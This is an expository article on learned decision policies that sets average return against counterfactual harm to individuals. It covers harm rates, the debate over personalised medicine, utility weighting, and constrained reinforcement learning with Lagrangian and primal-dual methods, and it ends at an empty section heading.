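# Average return and the worst-affected individuals in learned decision policies

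## What an average hides, and four meanings of "worst affected"

Policy learning uses past data to choose a rule, called a *policy*, for making decisions such as which drug a patient gets, which jobseekers receive counselling, or which version of a website a visitor sees. A policy maps the information on record about a person or situation to an action. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed overlapping versions of the subject, under names such as individualized treatment rules, empirical welfare maximization and reinforcement learning. In all of them, the usual goal is to find the policy with the best average result, but that policy can still leave some people worse off than they would have been without it.

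Much public advice relies on averages of this kind. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, examined the empirical papers in American Economic Association journals from 2015 to 2025 and found that around 70% made at least one policy recommendation. The theory Opocher reviews typically ranks options by expected welfare, which is a mean.

### Decisions over time and the expected return

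Many decisions come in sequences. A doctor who treats a chronic illness chooses a drug, sees how the patient does, and chooses again. The standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, which *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out as a loop between a decision-maker and its surroundings. It has five ingredients:

- The *state* $X_t$ is the information that the decision-maker has at step $t$, such as a patient's age, blood values and symptoms.
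- The *action* $A_t$ is the choice at that step, such as the drug for the coming month.
- The *outcome* $Y_t$ is a number for how well the step went, with higher numbers better. Reinforcement-learning texts call it the reward.
- The *transition probabilities* $P(x' \mid x, a)$ give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, fixes how much less a later outcome counts than an immediate one.

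A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A patient's record is not Markov if it omits an earlier treatment that left the infection resistant to a drug, and the model's predictions for that patient can then be wrong.

The *return* is the discounted sum of the outcomes, $\sum_t \gamma^t Y_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three months with an outcome of 10 each give a return of $10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1$. Returns vary, because people differ and because chance intervenes. The *expected return* of a policy $\pi$ is the mean over both:

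$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t Y_t\Big].$$

The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest $J(\pi)$. For a one-off decision, the sum has one term, so $J(\pi)$ is the mean outcome.

### Two outcomes for one person

To ask whether a policy left somebody worse off, we need a way to write down what would have happened otherwise, and *potential outcomes* provide one. Each person has an outcome $Y(1)$ that would occur with a treatment and an outcome $Y(0)$ that would occur without it, and the effect on that person is the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth-grader who might follow either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, we can observe only the test score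 from the programme the child followed.

Averages get around the problem, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)].$$

Pupils who took the new programme supply an estimate of the first mean and pupils who took the standard one supply the second, provided that something like random assignment makes the two sets comparable. The same works among people who share recorded characteristics $x$. The result is the *average effect in a group*, which the literature calls the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

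$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x].$$

For a single yes-or-no decision, the policy with the highest mean outcome treats everyone whose group has $\tau(x) > 0$ and nobody else.

### Harm rate, harm value and the reference action

A person suffers *counterfactual harm* when the outcome under the chosen action $a$ is worse than it would have been under some *reference action* $a'$, often the status quo or no treatment. There are two natural ways to add this up over a group. The *harm rate*, also called the fraction negatively affected, is the share of people who suffer such harm:

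$$\mathrm{HR}(x; a, a') = \Pr\{Y(a) < Y(a') \mid X = x\}.$$

The *harm value* is the average size of the loss, with a zero for everyone who loses nothing:

$$\mathrm{HV}(x; a, a') = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; Y(a') - Y(a)\} \mid X = x\big].$$

If ten people each lose a day of health, the harm rate is the same as if they each lost a decade, but the harm value is much smaller. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the two measures are equal. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) writes both as $\mathbb{E}[h(Y(a) - Y(a'))]$, where $h$ is any non-negative function that equals zero for gains. Setting $h$ to 1 for every loss gives the harm rate, and setting it to the size of the loss gives the harm value.

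Harm here means a shortfall in the outcome that the policy is supposed to raise, which is different from a side effect. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lung-cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients on the new combination and 65.8% of the placebo group had severe adverse events. A patient with a severe side effect may still live longer than without the drug, and that patient is not harmed if harm is measured by survival. The 1.4-point gap is a difference of averages, so the drug could have caused severe events in many patients and prevented them in nearly as many others.

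Both formulas require a choice of comparison action $a'$. Suppose a patient's outcome would be 5 without treatment, 6 on drug A and 8 on drug B. Drug A benefits this patient by 1 relative to no treatment and harms them by 2 relative to drug B. As Scauda and colleagues put it, "harm is inherently relative". A common philosophical account holds that an action harms someone if that person would have been better off had the action not occurred. Read literally, this account always compares with doing nothing. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue for a more flexible default. They suggest a placebo when asking whether a medicine harms, and standard clinical practice when asking whether a doctor was negligent.

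The reference can also be a whole policy. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, defines the harm rate for a change from any policy $\pi_0$ to any other policy $\pi_1$. If $\pi_0$ is the existing policy, the harm rate is the share of people who lose from the change. If there are two treatments and $\pi_0$ always assigns the one that $\pi_1$ does not, the harm rate is the share of people who would have done better on the treatment they did not get under $\pi_1$. These two harm rates can differ widely for the same new policy.

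In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define harm by more than a comparison of two actions. The person's resulting well-being must also fall below a default level. Under this definition, someone who goes from an excellent position to a good one may not have been harmed.

### Two groups with the same average effect

*Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) gives a small example of how much $\tau(x)$ leaves out. In one group a drug benefits 80% of people and harms 20%. In another it benefits 60% and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both ($0.8 - 0.2$ and $0.6 - 0$), so the policy with the best average treats everyone in both groups.

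Suppose further that the 40% whom the drug does not affect split evenly into people who recover anyway and people who never recover:

| Response to the drug | Group with harm | Group without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 80% | 60% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 20% | 0% |
| Recovers either way | 0% | 20% |
| Recovers in neither case | 0% | 20% |

A trial in either group would then find the same recovery rates, 20% without the drug and 80% with it. This is the basic reason data usually determine only a range for a harm rate.

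The arithmetic behind the example is general. Any individual effect is a gain minus a loss, one of which is zero, so taking means gives

$$\text{average effect} = \text{benefit value} - \text{harm value}.$$

Richens and colleagues prove this identity and conclude that someone who maximises the mean will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the others, so $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$ survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. The first treatment kills no one, but the second kills 20% of patients, half of whom (10% of all patients) would have survived without treatment.

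The same problem arises in sequences of decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, imagine four patients who face surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, $18 + 12 = 30$, but does worse than medication for half the patients at each step. Surgery followed by medication gives $18 + 11 = 29$ and cuts the harm rate, averaged over the two steps, from one half to one quarter. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such a trade-off can exist, not how often it occurs in real data.

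### Four meanings of "worst affected"

People who want to protect "the worst affected" can have quite different people in mind.

The "worst affected" may be the people with the lowest outcomes under a policy. Identifying them requires only the outcomes that the policy produces, with no reference action. Someone who was badly off before and gained a little still belongs to this group.

They may mean the people who end up worse off than under the reference. This depends only on the change in a person's outcome, not its level, so it includes a rich person who loses some money but not a poor person whose position stays the same.

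The "worst affected" may be the worst-off group, meaning people who share a recorded characteristic, such as a district, an age band or a diagnosis. The measure is then the group's mean, which can rise while some members lose, just as the overall average can.

Or they may mean the unlucky runs of a random process. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the return of each run as a random variable and the expected return as only its mean. The can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is an example with no people in it. When its battery is low, the robot can search for cans or wait. Searching normally earns a positive reward, but sometimes the battery dies and the robot has to be rescued, for a reward of −3. The chapter leaves the other numbers open. If a search brings 2 points nine times in ten and waiting always brings 1, the mean immediate reward from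 searching is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$. That is better than waiting, but one search in ten still ends in a rescue. The good and bad runs differ only by chance, because the robot, the state and the policy are the same in both.

The lowest outcomes are easy to confuse with the largest losses because researchers often compare the bottom tenth of a treated population with the bottom tenth of an untreated one. Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk* that this comparison may not describe any actual tenth of the population, since the people at the bottom with the treatment may not be the people at the bottom without it. A treatment can harm some people even when it improves the whole distribution of outcomes, meaning that for every threshold, at least as many people clear it as before.

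Kallus gives a model in which the harm rate is easy to compute. Let $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ both be normally distributed with standard deviation 1, let treatment raise the mean by $\bar\tau$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes. The individual effects then have mean $\bar\tau$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 - 2\rho}$, and the harm rate is $\Phi(-\bar\tau / \sqrt{2 - 2\rho})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a gain of $\bar\tau = 0.5$, nobody loses if $\rho = 1$, about 13% lose if $\rho = 0.9$, and about 36% lose if $\rho = 0$, even though the distributions of $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ are the same in all three cases.

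The field's terms do not specify which people a method protects. For example, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average among the worst-off fraction of cases, can apply to outcomes, individual effects or runs of a process.

### When the lowest outcome rises and someone still loses

Five people are enough to set these aims against each other. No chance enters, and each person's outcome with and without an intervention is known:

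| Person | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Mean | 5 | 5.2 | +0.2 |

The intervention raises both the mean and the lowest outcome, which goes from 1 to 4. Someone who maximises the average would therefore adopt it, as would someone who wants to raise the lowest outcome. But E loses 2 points, so the harm rate is one in five and the harm value is $2/5 = 0.4$, against a benefit value of $3/5 = 0.6$. Anyone who refuses to harm more than a tenth of the population has to reject the intervention. By the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, with a default level of 6, E has suffered no harm, since E's outcome of 7 is still above the default.

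The opposite conflict is also possible. An intervention that raised E from 9 to 14 and left everyone else unchanged would harm nobody and raise the mean to 6, but A would still be at 1.

Which group counts as worst off depends on how people are grouped. If A and B form one district and C, D and E another, the poorer district's mean rises from 3 to 4.5 while the richer one's falls from about 6.3 to 5.7. If A and E are grouped together instead, their mean rises from 5 to 5.5 and the mean of B, C and D stays at 5, so neither group's mean falls even though E loses 2 points.

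The choice of reference matters just as much. If the intervention is already in place and is then withdrawn, E gains 2 points and A loses 3, so the harm rate is again one in five. A 10% limit on the harm rate would therefore prevent a decision-maker from introducing the intervention, and also from removing it once it was in place.

Five responses to this problem are to maximise the average anyway, constrain an expected cost, cap the share of people harmed, protect the lower tail of outcomes, or protect the worst-off group. Their defenders disagree about whether data can reveal individual harm, whether such harm is the right thing to prevent, and how much protection reduces average return.

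## The case for maximising the expected outcome

Defenders of the average accept that choosing a policy by its average return can leave some people worse off. They answer that nobody can identify those people in advance, so the best anyone can do for them is to choose the action with the better expected outcome. On this view, concern about severe losses belongs in the values we assign to outcomes.

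The rule of acting only where $\tau(x) > 0$ is easy to derive. Let $\pi(x) = 1$ if the policy acts on people with recorded characteristics $x$, and $0$ if it leaves them with the reference. Everyone gets $Y(0)$, plus the difference $Y(1) - Y(0)$ if the policy acts, so the mean outcome is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[Y(0)] + \sum_x \Pr(x)\,\pi(x)\,\tau(x).$$

The policy does not affect the first term. In the sum, a group adds $\Pr(x)\tau(x)$ if the policy acts on it and zero otherwise, so the sum is largest when the policy acts exactly where $\tau(x) > 0$. Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population and have average effects of $+4$, $-1$ and $+2$. Acting on everyone raises the mean by 2.1, while acting on only the first and third groups raises it by 2.4.

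Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, derives the same rule for any number of actions, giving each group the action with the highest mean welfare among people with its characteristics. The choice for one group does not depend on the choice for another, but Manski points out that this holds only if the planner cares about total welfare, no shared budget limits the choices, and one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

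### How far a learned policy falls short

In practice $\tau(x)$ is estimated from a finite sample, so the learned policy will sometimes act on the wrong groups. The usual measure of the resulting loss is the *sub-optimality gap*, or regret, which is the mean outcome of the best policy minus that of the learned policy, averaged over random draws of the sample.

Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, studied a simple method, which is to run a randomised experiment and give each group whichever action did better in it. He bounded the gap for the worst possible distribution of outcomes within a known range of width $M$. If every group has $N$ people in each arm of the experiment, the bound, in the form Opocher gives it, reduces to

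$$\text{gap} \le \tfrac{M}{2}\, e^{-1/2} \sqrt{2/N} \approx 0.43\, M/\sqrt{N}.$$

When the outcome is recovery, so that $M = 1$, the gap is at most about 6 recoveries per hundred people with 50 people per arm, and at most about 3 with 200 per arm.

The same analysis applies to deciding how finely to divide people. Suppose half of a group recovers only with the treatment and the other half only without it. A policy that cannot tell the halves apart misses half of all possible recoveries, however much data it learns from. Splitting the group has a smaller worst-case gap than pooling it ($0.43$ against $0.5$), even with one person per arm in each half. So little data is enough because the worst case for pooling is so extreme, and Opocher notes that implausible worst cases are a common complaint against the approach.

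Many policies also have to be simple enough for a clerk or a nurse to apply. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, therefore fix a class of permitted policies in advance and choose the one with the highest estimated mean outcome, a method they call empirical welfare maximization. With $A_i$ the action that person $i$ received in the experiment, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i = \pi(X_i)\}\, Y_i}{\Pr(A_i \mid X_i)}.$$

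The inverse propensity weighting estimator uses data only from people who received the treatment that the policy $\pi$ would have given them, and it gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive that treatment.

The working-paper version, *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017), has the full bounds. If the experiment gave everyone at least a probability $\kappa$ of each action, the worst-case gap is at most $C\,(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$, where $C$ is a universal constant. No method can guarantee a gap below roughly $0.03\,M\sqrt{v/n}$ once $n \ge 16v$. Here $v$ is the *VC dimension* of the policy class, the largest number of people for whom it can produce every possible pattern of treating and not treating. For example, the class of policies that treat everyone above an age cutoff or everyone below one has $v = 2$. It can produce any pattern for two people of different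 ages, but with three it cannot treat the youngest and the oldest while skipping the one in between.

A short argument explains the shape of the bound. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in the class and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ had the highest estimate. The gap is therefore at most twice the largest estimation error of any policy in the class. Each estimate is an average over $n$ people, so its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. A richer class contains more policies that might look good by luck, so its largest error is bigger. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) describes this richness as how far one can overfit to random coin flips.

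The gap is the difference in expected outcome between the learned policy and the best policy in its class, and a very simple class may contain no good policy. Enlarging the class can improve the best available policy but makes it harder to find. The gap shrinks faster with the sample size $n$ when few people have an average effect near zero and the class contains the unrestricted best policy. In favourable cases, the rate approaches $1/n$.

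Athey and Wager extended the $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate to data from outside experiments, where nobody knows the probability that a person received the treatment. They estimate that probability, $\hat e(x)$, along with the mean outcome under each action, $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$, and give each person a score:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{A_i - \hat e(X_i)}{\hat e(X_i)(1 - \hat e(X_i))}\big(Y_i - \hat\mu_{A_i}(X_i)\big).$$

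Each person's score is a predicted effect plus a correction for how far the prediction missed their actual outcome. Errors in the two kinds of estimate are largely multiplied together, so each estimate can be fairly rough. The method chooses the policy that best matches the signs of the scores, giving more weight to large scores. The guarantee holds only in large samples, and only if the recorded characteristics capture whatever influenced both treatment and outcome or the data contain some other source of as-good-as-random variation in treatment.

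All these guarantees describe a method's average performance over many possible samples, and Opocher stresses that they do not cover the one recommendation a researcher makes. They also concern only the mean outcome, so a policy with no gap can still have a harm rate of 20%, as in the first of Wu and colleagues' two groups.

The same reasoning counts against adopting only what passes a significance test. Manski objects that error probabilities measure the chance of a wrong choice but not how much damage it does. According to Opocher, the econometrician Aleksey Tetenov calculated that a test at the 5% level is justified only if the planner gives the worst-case loss from adopting something inferior about 102 times as much weight as the worst-case loss from rejecting something superior. At the 1% level, the factor is about 970.

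### Deciding without the outcome nobody sees

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, defend maximising the average outcome against Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who want doctors to weigh a patient's probability of benefit against the probability of harm. In Dawid and Senn's example, 49% of patients with a given record recover if treated and 21% if untreated. They would treat these patients because 49% is higher than 21%, and a trial can estimate both rates. A trial cannot determine how many patients would recover only if untreated, which could be anything from 0 to 21%.

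Dawid and Senn argue that knowing how many patients the drug harms would not change the decision. A doctor who knew each patient's pair of potential outcomes should use it, but a doctor who doesn't has to average over the possibilities, and then only the share of patients who benefit minus the share who are harmed matters. That difference is 0.28 whether the drug harms nobody ($0.28 - 0$) or as many as possible ($0.49 - 0.21$). They also doubt that the pair exists. In their view, it makes sense only if the present state of the world fully determines the future, and even then our ignorance would leave us with probabilities.

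The ethical argument for maximising the expected outcome is that more patients recover. Suppose a drug benefits 49% of patients and harms 21%, and a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times that of harm. Since $0.49 < 3 \times 0.21 = 0.63$, the doctor withholds the drug, and 21 patients in a hundred recover where 49 could have. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the same point about deaths in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. Adding a limit on harm when minimising deaths cannot lower the minimum and may raise it, so "in general, more people will die". They say that they promote neither approach.

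The 28 lost recoveries follow from arithmetic, but calling the doctor's choice unethical also requires the premise that every recovery counts the same however it comes about. Someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one will reject that premise and may prefer to cap the harm rate. Critics of that position reply, among other things, that avoiding counterfactual harm can lead to intransitive choices.

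### Each person's prospects

One can argue for the drug without adding up recoveries across people. Suppose that of a hundred patients with the same record, 49 would recover only with the drug, 21 only without it, and 30 in neither case. Nobody knows which group any patient is in. Each patient who wants to recover would choose the drug, since it offers a 49% chance of recovery instead of 21%. A doctor who withholds it to protect the 21 patients it would harm gives all hundred worse odds, and denies those 21 a treatment they would have chosen themselves.

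The 21 patients harmed by the drug might still complain afterwards. But 51 treated patients will fail to recover, and nothing observable distinguishes those 21 from the 30 who would not have recovered without the drug either.

The argument applies to each group separately, which limits what it supports. In the example with three groups, a planner who had to treat everybody or nobody would treat everybody, and each member of the group with an average effect of $-1$ would have reason to refuse. The best policy in a restricted class can therefore give some people worse prospects than the reference does. Scarcity causes a similar problem. Dawid and Senn would give limited doses first to the patients with the highest average effect, which maximises recoveries but leaves patients further down the list without the gamble they would prefer.

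### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud turn this way of thinking into a definition. Let $u(y, a)$ be the utility of outcome $y$ under action $a$. An action $a$ causes *interventionist harm* to a person with characteristics $x$, relative to $a'$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(Y(a), a) \mid X = x] < \mathbb{E}[u(Y(a'), a') \mid X = x].$$

If utility is just the outcome and $a'$ is the reference, acting causes interventionist harm to a group when $\tau(x) < 0$, meaning the group loses on average. The unrestricted rule acts only where $\tau(x) > 0$, so it never causes this harm.

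Sarvet and Stensrud argue that maximising the expected outcome fits medical practice. Doctors often have two accepted treatments with equal average results, and some patients would die on one and survive on the other. A doctor who gives either treatment has met the standard of due care, though some patients suffer counterfactual harm.

Mueller and Pearl object that the definition misses harm that counterfactual analysis can find. They imagine a trial in which 49% of men recover with the drug and 21% without it, plus records of men who chose for themselves. In the records, 70% of men took the drug, and the recovery rate was 70% among both those who took it and those who declined. The men who declined and recovered make up $0.3 \times 0.7 = 21\%$ of the total. That accounts for every recovery the trial found without the drug, so no man who wanted the drug would have recovered without it. By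 the same reasoning, no man who declined it would have recovered with it. Treating all men therefore harms 21% of them, although the average effect is positive.

In their 2024 *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud reply that a man's preference is a characteristic a doctor can record. Among men who do not want the drug, its average effect is strongly negative, so treating them is also interventionist harm. If the doctor treats only the men who want it, 70% recover instead of 49%, and the harm is gone. Sarvet and Stensrud prove more generally that if an analyst can properly combine trial data with records of free choice, the data establish some counterfactual harm exactly when they establish interventionist harm in the whole trial population or among those with one of the two preferences.

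This answers the charge that interventionists overlook provable harm. It does not address harm that may exist but that the data cannot establish, or how much harm to accept. Dawid and Senn also think it highly implausible that trial volunteers and people choosing for themselves would be similar enough for their data to be combined.

### Severity and the badly off

A rule that maximises an expected outcome can value some units of outcome more than others. Dawid and Senn's general rule, stated in terms of a utility $U(y)$, is to act if $\mathbb{E}[U(Y(1)) \mid x] > \mathbb{E}[U(Y(0)) \mid x]$. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that a concave transformation of wealth, which rises more slowly as wealth increases, yields a standard welfare measure that is averse to inequality.

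Suppose everyone in a group has an outcome of 9 under the reference, while under the action 60% have an outcome of 16 and 40% have an outcome of 1. The action has the higher mean, $0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 1 = 10$. But if utility is $U(y) = \sqrt{y}$, the action's expected utility is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.8$ and the reference's is 3, so the reference is preferred. This calculation uses only the distribution of outcomes under each action, which a trial can provide.

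A concave utility protects people with low outcomes, but they may not be the people an intervention harms. In the earlier five-person example, the intervention moved A from 1 to 4 and E from 9 to 7. Using the square root of each outcome as the utility makes the intervention look even better, because A's gain counts as 1 and E's loss as only about 0.35.

If the outcome is only recovery or no recovery, applying a nonlinear utility to it has no effect, since any utility that prefers recovery gives the same decision. The utility can still depend on the action, as Sarvet and Stensrud allow. Let recovery be worth 1, non-recovery without treatment 0, and non-recovery after treatment $-c$, perhaps because of side effects. In Dawid and Senn's example, treating is better if $0.49 - 0.51c > 0.21$, that is, if $c$ is below about 0.55. Someone who especially dreads a death that follows treatment can therefore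 justify refusing the drug without using counterfactuals. The penalty applies to every treated patient who fails to recover, including those the drug did not harm.

### What the verdict depends on

In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug is good for men in general but bad for men who do not want it, so whether giving it to those men counts as interventionist harm depends on whether anyone asked them and recorded their answers. Manski shows that the best achievable mean never falls when more characteristics become available, and he treats the increase as the most a planner should pay for the extra information. If the law forbids using a characteristic such as race or gender, the planner must leave it out of $x$ even when it would improve the decision.

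The choice of utility is also open to debate. Sarvet and Stensrud call it "highly subjective", and Manski adopts the utilitarian aim throughout without claiming that it suits every setting.

The data also have to come from people like those the policy will affect. Dawid and Senn cite an arthritis study made up of two nearly identical trials. Patients in the two trials differed in important ways at the start, and their results differed even among those taking the same drug. Dawid and Senn think the sign of an average effect may still carry over to new patients when its exact size does not, and for a single yes-or-no decision the rule needs only the sign.

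## Constraining an expected cost or guarding the status quo

A utility function can give severe losses more weight, but someone has to choose the weight, and few doctors could say how many recoveries are worth one stroke. Many would find it easier to set a limit, such as five strokes per hundred patients, and look for the policy with the most recoveries within that limit. A decision-maker can also use the existing policy as the limit and replace it only when the data give high confidence that the new one is no worse. Both approaches restrict averages, so they can leave individuals unprotected.

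### Maximising the return within a limit

The *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $C_t$ to each step of the standard model. The cost might be a side effect, the energy a machine uses or the money a clinic spends. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of the problem:

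$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

Suppose a standard drug gives a mean outcome of 5 and causes no strokes, while an intensive drug gives 8 and causes a stroke in 20% of patients. The limit $d$ on the stroke rate is 0.05. If a hospital gives the intensive drug to a share $p$ of otherwise identical patients, the mean outcome is $5 + 3p$ and the stroke rate is $0.2p$. The highest mean within the limit is 5.75, at $p = 25\%$. So the best constrained policy may have to assign drugs at random among identical patients, which the best unconstrained policy never needs to do.

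With many steps, a change of action in one state alters how often later states come up, so the return is a complicated function of the policy. It becomes simple if we describe a policy by its *state-action frequencies*, the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $x$:

$$q(x,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(X_t = x, A_t = a).$$

Let $y(x,a)$ and $c(x,a)$ be the mean outcome and mean cost of action $a$ in state $x$, and let $\mu(x)$ be the share of runs that start in $x$. The best policy then solves a linear programme, a kind of problem that standard software handles well:

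$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q \ge 0}\quad & \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x,a} q(x,a)\,y(x,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{x,a} q(x,a)\,c(x,a) \le d, \\
& \sum_a q(x',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(x') + \gamma\sum_{x,a} P(x' \mid x,a)\,q(x,a) \ \text{ for every } x'.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line accounts for the time spent in $x'$, which comes either from runs that start there or from earlier states that lead there. Dividing $q(x,a)$ by the total frequency of state $x$ gives the policy's probability of choosing $a$ in that state.

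### The penalty weight and the duality gap

The linear programme needs known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Learning algorithms usually fold the limit into the objective instead, using a penalty weight $\beta \ge 0$ (the *Lagrange multiplier*):

$$L(\pi, \beta) = J(\pi) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

For a policy that stays within the limit, $L$ is at least as high as the return. The highest value of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best return within the limit, whatever $\beta$ is. The *dual problem* is to find the $\beta$ that gives the lowest bound. In the stroke example the bound is $5 + 0.05\beta + \max(0,\, 3 - 0.2\beta)$, which is 8 at $\beta = 0$, 6.5 at $\beta = 10$, 5.75 at $\beta = 15$ and 6 at $\beta = 20$. The lowest value, 5.75, equals the best mean the hospital can achieve within the limit.

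The difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum is the *duality gap*. If the hospital had to give all its patients the same drug, the best permitted mean would be 5 and the lowest bound would still be 5.75, so the gap would be 0.75. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero when the decision-maker can use any policy, including random ones. The theorem assumes that outcomes and costs are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit (*Slater's condition*).

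The proof averages the frequency tables of two policies. The set of achievable tables is convex, so some single policy produces the averaged table, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The best achievable return, drawn as a curve against the limit $d$, therefore never bends upwards, because mixing two policies always reaches the straight line between them. At every limit, a straight line touches this curve from above, and its slope is the right penalty weight. The weight also measures how much the best return rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the stroke limit from 0.05 to 0.06 lets the hospital treat 30% of patients intensively and raises the mean by 0.15, which is the weight of 15 times the 0.01 increase in the limit.

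Every limit corresponds to some penalty weight, and Paternain and colleagues argue that the limit is often much easier to specify than the weight. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the extra work of finding the weight as relatively simple and concludes that the constrained problem is otherwise no harder than the unconstrained one.

That conclusion needs qualifying in practice because real policies have a fixed form, such as a neural network of a given size. If policies of that form can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\epsilon$ in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and it grows with the penalty weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. Paternain and colleagues note that many networks in use output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution, so they cannot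 match every policy. A gap can also arise when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range of possible transition probabilities shrinks to a single value.

### Primal-dual training

*Primal-dual* methods learn the policy and the penalty weight together. In the version Paternain and colleagues analyse, training starts from $\beta = 0$ and repeats three steps:

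1. Treat $Y_t - \beta C_t$ as the outcome and train a policy on it with any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost $J_C(\pi)$.
3. Replace $\beta$ with $\max\{0,\ \beta + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so that the weight rises after a violation and falls when there is room to spare.

In the stroke example with $\eta = 40$, the weight starts at 0 and the trained policy gives everyone the intensive drug. The stroke rate exceeds the limit by 0.15, so the weight rises by 6 each round. After three rounds it reaches 18, the drug no longer looks worthwhile, and the policy gives it to nobody. The weight then falls by 2 a round until it reaches 14, where the policy gives the drug to everyone again and the weight jumps to 20. From then on it cycles through 20, 18, 16 and 14. The policy gives the drug to everyone in one of every four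 rounds, so the average over rounds is the correct 25%. But the policy from any single round is wrong, and stopping at a weight of 14 would leave the hospital with a stroke rate four times the limit.

Large systems usually update the policy and the weight in parallel, but change the weight more slowly. Hazra and colleagues report that such methods tend to oscillate and exceed their limits. An earlier alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization (Joshua Achiam and colleagues, 2017), avoids a separate weight update. It keeps each new policy close to the current one, where it can bound the loss of return and the excess cost. Its approximations make it slow and can reduce performance.

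Some violations occur because the algorithm underestimates the cost of its actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the costs that algorithms predicted during training with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low, both for Constrained Policy Optimization and for a primal-dual method. An algorithm that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose estimate is too low by chance. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.75. Gao and colleagues add an extra cost near states that previously proved unsafe, which substantially reduced violations in their experiments.

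### Bounds on the shortfall and the violation

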